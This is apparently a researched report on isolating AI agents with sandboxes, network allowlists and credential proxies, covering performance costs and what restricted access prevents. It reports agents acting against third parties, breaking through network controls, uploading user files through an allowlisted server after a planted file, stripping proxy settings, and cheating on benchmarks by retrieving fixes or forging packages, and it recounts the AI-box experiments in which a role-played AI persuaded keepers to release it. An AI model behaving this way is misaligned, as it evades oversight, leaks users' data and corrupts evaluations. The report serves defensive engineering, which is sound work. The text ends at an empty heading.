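# Isolating AI agents from networks and sandboxing their tools: what it costs and when organisations adopt it

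## What does it mean to isolate an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. Tools, such as a command line, a browser or a package installer, let the model do more than write text. Isolating an agent, which engineers also call containment, means setting technical limits on what its actions can reach, whatever it tries to do. The tools run in a restricted environment called a sandbox, which can be anything from a few rules on a laptop to a machine room with no outside connection.

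A small programming job shows what isolation can limit. A developer asks an agent to fix a program that gets some dates wrong. The agent reads the source files, runs the tests to see which fail, and edits the code. It finds that it needs a newer date library, installs it from a public registry and runs the tests again. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*, which describes an open-source sandbox, that even a job this small needs network access, credentials and a way to hand back changed files. Each of these can also lead to harm. Data can leave over the network, a program that can read a credential can send it anywhere, and the changed files may go into use before anyone has reviewed them.

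A language model only produces text, some of which requests actions, such as running a program's tests. A separate program, often called a scaffold, reads each request, runs the command and returns the result to the model as more text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its testing framework, Inspect, around this separation. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it in response to the model's requests. Because every action passes through ordinary software before it reaches the machine, ordinary software can confine it without anyone having to understand or trust the model's reasoning.

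The scaffold itself then needs protection. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

Developers also train models to behave well and add filters that catch bad requests, which makes harmful actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of attacks by planted instructions, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time with single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. Isolation limits what an agent is able to do, and the same limits hold whether the trouble comes from a careless user, an outside attacker or the model choosing an unexpected route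 to its goal. These limits cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

### The ladder of isolation

Suppose the date package contains malicious code that runs when the agent installs the package. How far that code gets depends on what the sandbox shares with its host, the machine running the sandbox.

The weakest form of isolation is a set of rules enforced by the host's own operating system. The core of that system, the kernel, controls files, memory and network connections, and programs request access to them through system calls. Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and Seatbelt on Apple's macOS, make the kernel refuse some of those requests. For example, the agent's commands may be allowed to write to the project folder but not to open the folder that holds the developer's login keys. The agent and the host still share everything else, including the kernel.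 *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a sandbox of this type, therefore treats the host kernel as trusted and does not count kernel flaws among the threats its tool defends against. The developers of gVisor, a rival approach, describe a program behind such rules as "only one system call away from host compromise". If a permitted call can reach a kernel bug, a malicious package could use it to take over the developer's whole machine.

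A container gives the sandboxed program its own file tree, list of processes and memory cap, but it still shares the host's kernel. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, stress that code in a container calls the host kernel directly, and that the most important barrier is a filter on system calls. That filter cannot be very tight, because a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 different system calls to run without problems, although a trivial Linux program needs only 15. A kernel bug that code in one container can trigger exposes the host and every other container on it. In the first version of Lambda, its service for running customers' code, Amazon relied on containers only to separate the functions of a single customer, and always gave different customers different virtual machines.

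gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. It intercepts each system call and handles it in its own reimplementation of Linux, written in a language that rules out the commonest class of memory errors. When a program in the sandbox asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table, and the host kernel never receives the call. Some requests do need the host's help. For those gVisor makes calls of its own from a restricted list and never passes the original one through. To break out, the malicious package would have to exploit gVisor's kernel and the host's Linux kernel together, and gVisor's developers note that the two share no code. A flaw in gVisor alone leaves the attacker in a process with very few rights on the host. The package keeps whatever files and connections the operator granted to the sandbox, since gVisor does nothing about those.

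A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own complete kernel, kept apart from the host by features of the processor. The package could take over that kernel entirely and still be confined to the microVM. KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, sits between the microVM and the host, along with a monitor program that supplies a few simulated devices. Amazon's monitor, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaces; KVM adds another 120,000. Agache and colleagues also leave disk traffic, scheduling and memory management to the host's Linux. A flaw in KVM could therefore expose the host and every microVM on it, much as a kernel bug does with containers, but a microVM exposes far less of the host to attack.

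It is debatable whether a microVM isolates an agent better than gVisor does. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but its *Security Model* warns that the code which simulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system safer. In *SideKernel*, a paper on a microVM sandbox for Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) ranks microVMs above containers but finds the comparison with Seatbelt's rules hard to settle without specifying which attacks are meant. Ranking sandboxes by type is a decent rule of thumb, but a carelessly configured microVM can be worse than a carefully configured sandbox of a lower-ranked type.

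All of these arrangements can leave the agent's code on the same processor as other people's programs, and some attacks, the best known of which is Spectre, infer those programs' data from traces in the hardware. gVisor and virtual machines don't stop these attacks, but giving the agent a separate machine does, because no other program runs on it. If that machine still shares a network with others, the malicious package can exploit a vulnerable service on a neighbouring machine just as it could exploit a kernel bug. The next user of the agent's machine is also exposed if the package has altered its firmware, the software built into the hardware. For this reason, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, ask that test hardware be returned to a pristine state after every run.

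The strictest form of isolation is the air gap, the absence of any direct or indirect network connection between a system and the outside world. Ghosh's microVMs have no network card, but they are not air-gapped because they reach approved sites through a program on the host. Behind a true air gap, the package cannot contact anyone outside. Staff still move between the system and the outside world, and they carry things in and out. Babcock and colleagues expect developers to create unintended connections when they run into technical problems, and they mention radio emissions as another leak. They add that an air gap does not stop the system inside from tampering with its own test records.

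### Two boundaries

The ladder's rungs below the air gap are ranked by how hard it is to get from the sandbox to the host. A sandbox may also be able to contact other machines. Prasakis calls its border with the host the south boundary and its border with those other machines the north boundary. Controls on the south side keep an agent from deleting the developer's files or installing malware. Controls on the north side keep data from leaving the sandbox and protect third parties from the agent.

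Engineers protect the host with the mechanisms on the ladder, and the network by limiting outbound access, or egress. They either switch this access off or allow only destinations on an allowlist, usually through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each connection. gVisor's developers leave network policy to such separate controls. In its testing protocol, AISI treats host isolation, network isolation and which tools the model gets as independent choices.

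A strong sandbox with open outbound access therefore protects only the host. If the malicious date package runs in the best microVM available, the developer's laptop is safe, but the package can still send the source code and any credentials it finds in the sandbox to its author, or attack a third party from the developer's network address. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents under test that acted against real people and organisations over the open internet while leaving the institute's virtual-machine sandbox intact.

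Data can leak through even a narrow opening. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a full virtual machine with an allowlist, which had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot function without them. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission for everything the destination can do, and its repaired proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own credential. The same caution applies to the package registry in the bug-fixing job, since a server that fetches things on a caller's behalf can also be used to send data out.

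The network boundary is also unsafe if the host boundary is weak. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) argues for enforcing both because an agent that can write to the wrong files can escape the sandbox and then use the host's connection. An agent may also break through the network controls, as OpenAI's did in 2026 on its way to the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Three settings

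What a given rung costs, and who is glad to have it, depends on where the agent runs.

On a user's own computer, the sandbox runs alongside the owner's editor, login keys and private files. Wang and Zheng describe agents running many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute, on a machine where the developer may have no administrator rights. The person who would have to switch the sandbox on bears any delay or awkward set-up, and also much of the harm if it is off. The usual alternative is the permission prompt, where the user must approve an action before the agent carries it out. This relies on the user being able to judge the action. Anthropic thought this reasonable for programmers using Claude Code, but gave Cowork a virtual machine because office workers cannot be expected to read commands. A light sandbox may also cover less than its owner thinks. According to Anthropic's documentation,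 Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs but not some other parts of a session, such as external tool servers.

A company that offers an agent as a service runs it on its own machines for many customers at once, so it has to protect its infrastructure, and its customers from one another. This is an old problem in cloud computing, and well-tested products exist to solve it, but the company pays for their overhead on every session. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, for example, it does so in a gVisor container with a file system that lasts only for the session. Such an agent cannot access anything on the user's computer, which limits both the damage it can do and its usefulness.

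An AI developer's training and test environments differ from other settings because the agent may be an unreleased model and the purpose is to find out what it can do. Outside evaluators such as AISI work in the same way. They may switch off the filters that a public product would have, and some of AISI's tests ask the agent to try to escape. AISI also found it hard to predict which tools a model will need for a long task, which makes it difficult to write a tight allowlist in advance. The developer wants fast and realistic results, but a failure at the network boundary can harm third parties who never agreed to take part.

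### From Lampson's note to the AI box

Long before AI agents, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) discussed how a customer could give private data to someone else's program and be sure that it could not pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would suffice, but Lampson called this "quite impractical" because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. His workable alternative was to trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls.

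Lampson also sorted leaks into three types. Some pass through storage that another program can read later. Others pass through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, in which a program could encode a few bits; the Cowork upload was a leak of this type. The rest pass through covert channels, which were never meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. Blocking covert channels may require deliberately slowing the program down. Lampson expected this to be expensive, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead.

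Writers on advanced AI treated the AI itself as the adversary. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman AI in sealed hardware would talk its keeper into releasing it. He tested this by playing the AI in typed conversations of at least two hours with people who were sure they would refuse. Babcock and colleagues report that he persuaded people to let him out even though they had money at stake, and that others repeated the result. The participants kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined an AI that only answers questions and found even that hard to control. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated Lampson's problem for AI and proposed a stricter confinement protocol.

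Much of this literature was pessimistic. Yampolskiy's later survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable. The proof shows only that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. A sandbox doesn't depend on such a procedure, because it blocks classes of action, including harmless ones. Chalmers's remark is harder to answer, since a system that lets nothing out is of no use to anyone. The agents of 2026 are also far less isolated than the systems imagined in that debate, because their operators give them command lines and network connections from the start.

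Babcock and colleagues shifted the argument towards how much containment burdens developers. They complained that the proposals of the time looked too burdensome for any project with competitors, and they sorted containment measures into three levels. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the system or its development, and heavy ones severely hinder performance, development or usefulness. They thought research in 2016 needed nothing beyond light measures, and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything more burdensome.

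## How much computing time and engineering work does a sandbox add?

A sandbox makes an agent only a few per cent slower on most jobs, because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The delay is larger on jobs that read many files. In training runs with thousands of sandboxes, memory becomes a bigger problem than time. Someone also has to build and maintain the sandbox.

### Where the delay comes from

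A sandbox has to start before an agent's command can run in it. Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a word, on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen processor and 8 GB of memory. Their lightweight sandbox, Sandlock, added about 5 ms, mostly to build the kernel's rules. Docker, a widely used container program, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second, because it has to set up a file tree and a separate view of the system.

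The usual start-up figure for a microVM comes from an early post by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which gave less than 125 ms for Firecracker on one of its large servers. Northflank, which sells hosted sandboxes, still quotes 125 ms in *firecracker vs cloud hypervisor*, and gives less than 100 ms for Cloud Hypervisor, the rival monitor it mainly uses. These figures cover only the time until the operating system is up. Downloading and unpacking the agent's packages can take far longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages on a host that had no copy of its image, the packaged file tree from which a sandbox starts. The container took 17.4 s to be ready, including 15.0 s to download and unpack the packages over a fast connection.

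Operators can avoid most of this wait by keeping a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the packages already loaded. Restoring one took 0.29–0.42 s in the same study. But snapshots take up storage, and the operator has to guess which packages the agent will need. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first step.

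Once the sandbox is running, checks on system calls add a little time to each call. An account of gVisor's use at the Chinese payments company Ant puts interception at about 800 ns, compared with about 70 ns for an ordinary call (gVisor, 2021). *SysComb* (2026) measured one of the simplest calls at 166 ns without a sandbox and at 2,658 to 12,019 ns when a separate monitoring program had to decide on it. The slowest of these took about 70 times as long as the call without a sandbox, but even at that rate 100,000 calls would add only about 1.2 s. Sandlock avoids most of this delay by having the kernel enforce fixed rules and using its monitor only when a decision depends on what the program is doing. Wang and Zheng found that Redis, a database that makes heavy use of the network, ran as fast in Sandlock as outside it, while in Docker it ran at about 76% of that speed. When Sandlock's rules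 name particular hosts, the monitor has to handle each message, which increased the time for a round trip on the same machine from 20 to 55 µs.

File access is slower under gVisor because a read passes through the substitute kernel and then the host's. Pure calculation is barely slower, since gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no extra overhead for using memory already allocated to the program.

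*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives figures from a working deployment of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, which designed a gVisor sandbox for them. gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 ms that a model took to reply. It also added 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, but this mattered little because the agents rarely had to wait for files. Maiti does not describe a benchmark alongside these figures, so they are better read as one operator's estimates.

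### What this does to a whole run

Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls and the model spends 2 seconds on each, or 200 seconds in total. If every call starts a new sandbox, the added delay depends on the type of sandbox. The table uses the approximate start-up times that Wang and Zheng list, though they benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves.

| Sandbox | Start-up per call | Added to 200 s | Increase |
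|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 5 ms | 0.5 s | 0.25% |
| bubblewrap (rules in the host's kernel) | 30 ms | 3 s | 1.5% |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 10 s | 5% |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 20 s | 10% |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | 30 s | 15% |

If an operator starts one sandbox and keeps it for the whole run, the start-up delay occurs only once, and even Docker's 0.3 s is a negligible part of the total. The agent's workload can then affect running time more than the choice of sandbox. If the agent also builds a large program and spends 60 s reading files, 40% overhead makes the build 24 s longer, which is 48 times the delay that Sandlock's start-up added across all hundred calls.

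The same sandbox can slow some kinds of work more than others. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a tool that enforces rules on an agent's processes, files and connections from inside the operating system. With 32 rules loaded, the tool added 1.9% to the time taken by a replay of 68 tool actions by an agent and 6.5% to the time taken by a build of the Linux kernel. The agent's waits for the model hid most of the added time, while the build started processes and read files without pausing.

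Much heavier isolation can also add little to the total time a task takes. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent in one virtual machine and its file and network controls in a second. The processor's hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each on a small Radxa development board, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. Local work per task took 33% longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 s, but the whole task took only 7% longer, rising from 85.7 to 91.4 s. Such small differences are hard to measure with real agents. For example, the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner in the more isolated set-up, where the agent happened to take fewer steps.

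These percentages are low because the models are slow. If the model took 0.2 s per call, Sandlock's 5 ms would add 2.5%, and starting a new Docker container for every call would more than double the run time.

### Thousands of sandboxes at once

Developers train agents by having a model attempt many tasks and reinforcing what works. Each attempt gets its own sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek built for this. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes. One cluster of about 160 machines starts about 3 million a day and has run 380,000 at once. Training the company's V4.1 model later raised demand to millions at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

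Processor time is not the main limit. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. They kept their memory while they waited, typically for about 15 minutes and sometimes for over three hours. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) puts Firecracker's memory overhead at 3 MB per microVM, but that counts only the monitor program on the host. DeepSeek has run up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one machine. If the cluster's 250 TB of memory is spread evenly across its machines, each microVM would have about 2 GB and each container about 0.5 GB at those densities. A microVM doesn't necessarily need four times as much memory as a container, because the two types do different work and Huang and colleagues don't present these densities as hard limits.

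MicroVMs waste memory in ways that containers don't. The guest system and the host may each keep a copy of the same file data, and the guest doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. DeepSeek let its microVMs share one copy of the file data, which cut peak memory use by 40% in a test but raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) had the software that runs the agent report when it was waiting and when a tool had finished, so that the host could reclaim the right memory. On a Xeon server with 256 GB, this reduced the memory held for six test tasks by 34–45%, but the tasks took 1–5% longer.

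Memory can limit smaller operators too. *TenonAgent* (2026) ran agents in parallel Firecracker microVMs on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory. When all the sandboxes started without coordination, the hosts ran out of memory and only 20–70% of attempts succeeded.

Downloading images is the other large source of overhead. DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 TB of images and task files in one week, far more than one machine can store, and most images served only a few sandboxes per job. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, downloading every image in full lengthened the job from about 35 minutes to over an hour. The company now fetches only the parts that a sandbox reads, which were 4% to 13% of an image in its samples.

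Training would involve some of this overhead even if the agent were completely trustworthy, because each attempt needs its own copy of the task's files and programs to avoid spoiling the next. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaced containers with a lighter alternative and prepared its environments faster. But when 256 environments ran on one machine, competition for the disk and processor slowed both the containers and the lighter alternative.

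### Graphics processors and awkward software

Work on graphics processors (GPUs), which many machine-learning jobs need, often ends up in a weaker sandbox. Firecracker supported no accelerators when Amazon released it. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, describes a home-made sandbox for one developer's laptop that normally runs the agent in a full virtual machine. GPU jobs run in a container instead, because giving the virtual machine the GPU would have been too much trouble. Winninger regards the container as the weaker boundary, and an attacker who took over the GPU's driver could escape it. gVisor would have been hard to substitute because its GPU support was experimental and lagged behind current drivers. Consumer laptops also lack the features that divide one GPU among several virtual machines.

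DeepSeek has server hardware that can split a GPU into isolated parts, but it runs its short GPU jobs in reused containers, with only a best-effort clean-up between jobs. Reusing containers saves start-up time but risks one job leaving something behind for the next.

Other software fails because gVisor's substitute kernel doesn't behave exactly like Linux. A build tool may rely on a system file that the substitute doesn't provide, or on behaviour that it gets slightly wrong. Some programs contain timing bugs that show up only when system calls are slower. A post on the gVisor blog discusses how to check tens of thousands of software-engineering tasks for such problems. Engineers can't do this entirely by hand, because for each failure they have to find out whether the task also fails in an ordinary container, and then what Linux would have done.

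A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, but the product built around it may still limit what a programmer can do. Prasakis ran 23 tests of what a programmer could do in five microVM sandboxes for Apple computers. Docker's product and Prasakis's own SideKernel each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. Some of those three serve other purposes, so the scores are not a general ranking. Light sandboxes use the host's kernel and have fewer such problems. Wang and Zheng, for example, ran several common build and test tools in Sandlock after giving each one access to its temporary folders.

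### Building it and keeping it running

A single developer can build a basic sandbox. Winninger's took about 1,500 lines of scripts and settings, though Winninger calls it a prototype and would now replace most of it with OpenShell, an open-source product from Nvidia. A stricter sandbox takes much more work. Ghosh's microVM sandbox has about 25,600 lines of code and 340 unit tests. Tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh fixed. The first version still runs without the extra confinement that Firecracker offers for its monitor program.

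Once built, a sandbox needs upkeep. Ghosh specifies exact versions of Firecracker and the guest's kernel to keep runs repeatable, so somebody has to move to a newer version whenever a security fix comes out. At DeepSeek, storing an agent's tools in each task's image would mean rebuilding every image that contains a tool whenever that tool is updated, and in one week the company's containers drew on more than 100,000 sets of task files. Huang and colleagues now store the operating system, the task and the tools separately and stack them when a sandbox starts.

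The nine agents in Maiti's account ran on separate machines. Even in this small fleet, an audit found that machines ran different versions of the same software and that only some had certain security settings. The company went through three generations of its machine image in five weeks.

Faults take time to trace, and in training they can also corrupt the result. An agent at DeepSeek searched its whole file system with an ordinary command and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another started a program that prints endlessly, and the sandbox's log grew to tens of gigabytes. If a shared service such as a package mirror goes down, agents fail tasks they could have done, and the training process may penalise them for it. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of each such service.

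Logging itself need not slow the agent much. *Agent-Warden* (2026) recorded processes and file changes from inside the kernel and added 0.2–3.5% overhead to a deliberately busy workload. Keeping records that the agent cannot alter adds more delay. Airlock can hold back each new secure connection until an outside ledger has confirmed the entry, which took about a quarter of a second per connection and lengthened tasks by another 4%.

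A company can hand much of this work to a host such as Modal, E2B or Daytona and pay for sandboxes as it uses them. The bill depends on whether the host charges for a sandbox's whole life or only for the processor time it uses. In the baseline set-up that Abdollahi and colleagues tested, local work took 15.5 s of an 85.7 s task. A customer charged for the sandbox's whole life would pay for about 5.5 times as many seconds as one charged only for the local work. A host that charges only for processor time still has to keep memory available while the agent waits, and recover that cost through its rates.

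## What can an agent no longer do when its network access is restricted?

A coding agent without internet access can no longer fetch packages or read web pages that nobody anticipated it would need. It can still do most programming tasks if somebody has already installed the software they require.

Suppose the developer from the earlier bug-fixing job asks the agent to upgrade the project to a new major version of its date library. The new version is in a public registry, and a guide to the changes is on the library's website. How well the agent can do this depends on which of the two it can reach.

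### Open access

With open access, the agent reads the guide, searches for other people's reports of the same upgrade, and installs the new version along with anything else it needs. Nobody has to maintain a list of exceptions. But the agent also reads text that strangers wrote, and it can send data anywhere. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, warns of planted instructions, leaked code and credentials, malicious packages, and content with licence restrictions. An upgrade guide could contain an instruction like the one in the document's example, where a bug report includes a request to run a short script that sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server.

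### A proxy with an allowlist

A simple filtering proxy checks only the name of each destination against the allowlist. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a stricter proxy that reads each request inside the encrypted connection, so its rules can also cover the path on the server and the type of request. Codex users can also limit the agent to request types that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent could still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

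An agent can still install a date library, because the preset allowlists cover the big package registries, but its online guide may not load. OpenAI's preset of about 70 domains omits Read the Docs, where many Python projects publish their manuals. It includes GitHub, the largest host of public code, so the agent can often read the guide's source text there instead. Allowlists suit research less well than programming. Anthropic warns users of one of its research tools that literature searches will work behind an allowlist but some full-text downloads will fail, because the free copy of an article can be on any server.

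Somebody has to add missing sites to the allowlist, and OpenAI says that finding the right ones "might take some trial and error". In Anthropic's cloud sessions, each environment has its own allowlist. A company's administrators can't push one list to every employee's environments, but they can offer a shared environment with a standard list. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that logs what a rule would block without blocking it, so an operator can correct the list before enforcing it.

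Another way to handle exceptions is to ask a person. Ghosh's sandbox holds a connection to an unlisted site for up to two minutes while someone on the host decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's own deployment of Codex also requires approval for unknown domains (Vaughan, 2026, *Running Codex Safely*). This works if somebody is at the keyboard, but an agent running unattended overnight won't be able to reach the unlisted site.

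How a block is reported also affects what an agent can do next. Vaughan reports that OpenAI's deployment silently denies requests to blocked destinations. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* returns an error with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. An agent that receives the reason for a failed download can report the blocked site or look for another way to do the job.

Some services on the list can themselves connect to other sites. Programs written in Go usually download packages through a public proxy that fetches code from GitHub and elsewhere on request. *Avalon-M1* notes that this proxy will also serve later versions of the project an agent is repairing, including the fix, and that copies of the project under other owners contain the same versions. It therefore blocks the paths to the project and its copies before allowing the proxy. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*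 (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek's report that its agents used such proxies to get code from GitHub.

Broad entries are a similar problem. Anthropic's default list includes every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage.

A proxy also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Programs often get their proxy configuration from settings inside the sandbox, and *Arctic-SWE* (2026), another paper on training coding agents, warns that the model can see and remove those settings. The network itself therefore has to block direct connections.

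### Package mirrors and stored web pages

A package mirror lets the sandbox install packages without contacting the public registry. The upgrade succeeds if the mirror holds the new version of the date library and everything that version depends on. Mirrors that fetch missing packages on demand are the most convenient, but they need an outside connection that an agent might exploit, as OpenAI found with its own mirror in 2026. A fixed collection of packages avoids that risk, but somebody has to predict what the agent will need.

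An operator who restricts an agent's network access has to predict which packages it will need, and the agent can fail because it chose a suitable version of a library but the operator supplied a different one. Ding and colleagues tested this with the training system in *LEGO-RL* (2026), which puts the packages that a task's tests need into the sandbox image. They reconstructed the collection of packages it would build for 11 Go tasks whose reference solution changes a package's version. The reference solution failed on 8 of the 11 tasks with no network and no added packages, but passed on all of them with the collection. They also tried 15 other patches that had passed the official tests. Six failed with the collection because they used package versions that the reference solution did not, and all six passed once Ding and colleagues supplied those versions. They had picked the tasks because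 they expected trouble, so 6 in 15 is not a general failure rate. In training, a failure of this kind would penalise the agent for a correct solution.

An agent without live web access can read a stored copy of the upgrade guide, just as it can install the package from a mirror. Codex has a search mode that uses an index maintained by OpenAI instead of fetching live pages. The agent can read the guide if OpenAI has already stored it, but a newly published guide may be missing. The index also makes it harder for an attacker to write a page for a particular victim at short notice. However, a page may already contain planted instructions when OpenAI stores it, so Vaughan's claim that the index eliminates the main route for such instructions from the web goes too far.

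### No outbound access

When Codex launched in May 2025, its agents had no internet access. Each ran in a container preloaded with the user's code and dependencies, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). The cloud version now runs the user's setup script with full internet access, then by default disconnects before the agent starts. Codex also keeps the network off by default when it runs on a user's own computer.

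For the upgrade, the developer names the new version of the date library in the setup script. The agent can then run the project's tests, see which calls break, and read the library's source to find out why. It can't read the guide unless the package includes it. If the new version needs something that the script didn't install, the agent can't continue until the developer notices, changes the script and starts again. At the strictest setting in Anthropic's cloud sessions, the setup script has no network access either, so it can't install the new version.

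These settings rarely cut off all network access. The agent still needs to reach its model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, GitHub stays reachable at every setting through a separate proxy. Any connectors the user has enabled to outside services also keep working, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which this kind of route went unnoticed. The experimenters had switched off Codex's web search, but a second search tool remained available through an app service. Agents tried to use it in only 15 of 8,424 runs, but the experimenters excluded every block of runs in which this happened and could not afford to repeat them all. Closing every such route requires an air gap, with the model running inside the isolated network.

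For *cua-speedrun* (2026), three reviewers checked the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software, and agreed that 295 (80%) do not require a live public service. Some of those 295 still need files downloaded during setup.

### How much success does a restriction cost?

Few studies compare the same agents with and without internet access, and most of those that do are about cheating. Coding benchmarks usually take real bugs from public projects, so the fixes are online too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran one such benchmark, the 731-task SWE-bench Pro. Jain limited the agents' network access to package registries and removed the project's history from the sandbox, because it can also contain the fix. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0%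 for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

These scores fell mostly because the models could no longer look up the answers. An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, which would account for about 55 points of its original score. With network access restricted, its score fell by 14 points. If all the lost successes came from those runs, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

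Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found much the same. One model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed faulty tasks and blocked every connection except the one to the model. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so programming tasks of this type don't require the internet. But the researchers had checked that the reference solution to every task passes in its prepared sandbox, and a company that disconnects its agents for everyday work would have to do that preparation itself.

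Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much web access helps agents with upgrades, in *BeyondSWE*. Of their benchmark's 500 tasks, 178 ask the agent to adapt a project to a new version of a library that is already installed. They ran eight models with and without web search and page-reading tools, and blocked access to the project's own repository so that agents couldn't copy the answer. On the upgrade tasks, the tools changed success rates by between −2.3 and +5.0 percentage points, with an average gain of about 1.3 points. The average gain was about 3.4 points on bugs in scientific and engineering software, which often need specialist knowledge.

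Searching sometimes did harm. One agent wrongly assumed that a project used a newer version of the web framework Django, searched for advice on that version, and made a change that broke the tests.

Both groups had the same command line, so this comparison measures what search tools add, although the groups' prompts also differed. Cutting off the whole network could reduce performance more, especially if the new library were not already installed. None of these studies compares performance on ordinary work, with no answer to copy, across open access, an allowlist and no access.

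Cutting off network access doesn't stop agents from cheating either. Some of the agents that Dan and colleagues tested couldn't download a fix, so they altered the local package store or supplied a forged package version from inside the sandbox. The testers now apply each agent's patch to a clean container before grading it. Open access does more lasting damage in training. *Arctic-SWE* notes that testers can correct an inflated score by tightening the test, but a model rewarded for looking up answers has learned to do it and needs retraining.

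### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

When the upgrade is finished, the agent pushes its changes to GitHub and asks the team to review them. To do this, it needs a token, a secret string that proves to GitHub that the request is authorised. Developers often put tokens in an environment variable, where any command the agent runs can read them. The malicious package from the earlier example could send the token to the package's author, who could use it long after the session ended.

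A credential proxy lets the agent use the token without holding it. In Ghosh's design, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, which is useless to a thief outside that sandbox. The agent writes an ordinary request with the placeholder where the token belongs. A proxy on the host checks that the request is going to the one site the token is meant for, replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks it. The proxy also removes the token from replies, in case the site repeats it.

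Anthropic offers the same arrangement in its cloud sessions. A user stores a key and lists the sites that should receive it, and the proxy adds the key after a request leaves the virtual machine. Sessions can then reach those sites even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block them.

The agent can still misuse a credential while it is running. Anthropic's GitHub proxy lets the agent use GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session, and it blocks branch deletion. It does not limit which branches the agent may change, so an agent following planted instructions could push bad code to the main branch unless the team has protected that branch on GitHub.

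Some tools stop working behind such a proxy. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to swap in a secret, and Ghosh's proxy refuses partial downloads and long-lived two-way connections to sites where it does this. Anthropic's proxy rejects one of GitHub's two APIs, so the usual command for opening a pull request fails and the agent must use the other API. These losses are small compared with losing GitHub altogether, and they are worth accepting because a stolen token is among the worst things that can leave a sandbox.

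### Realism against safety in testing

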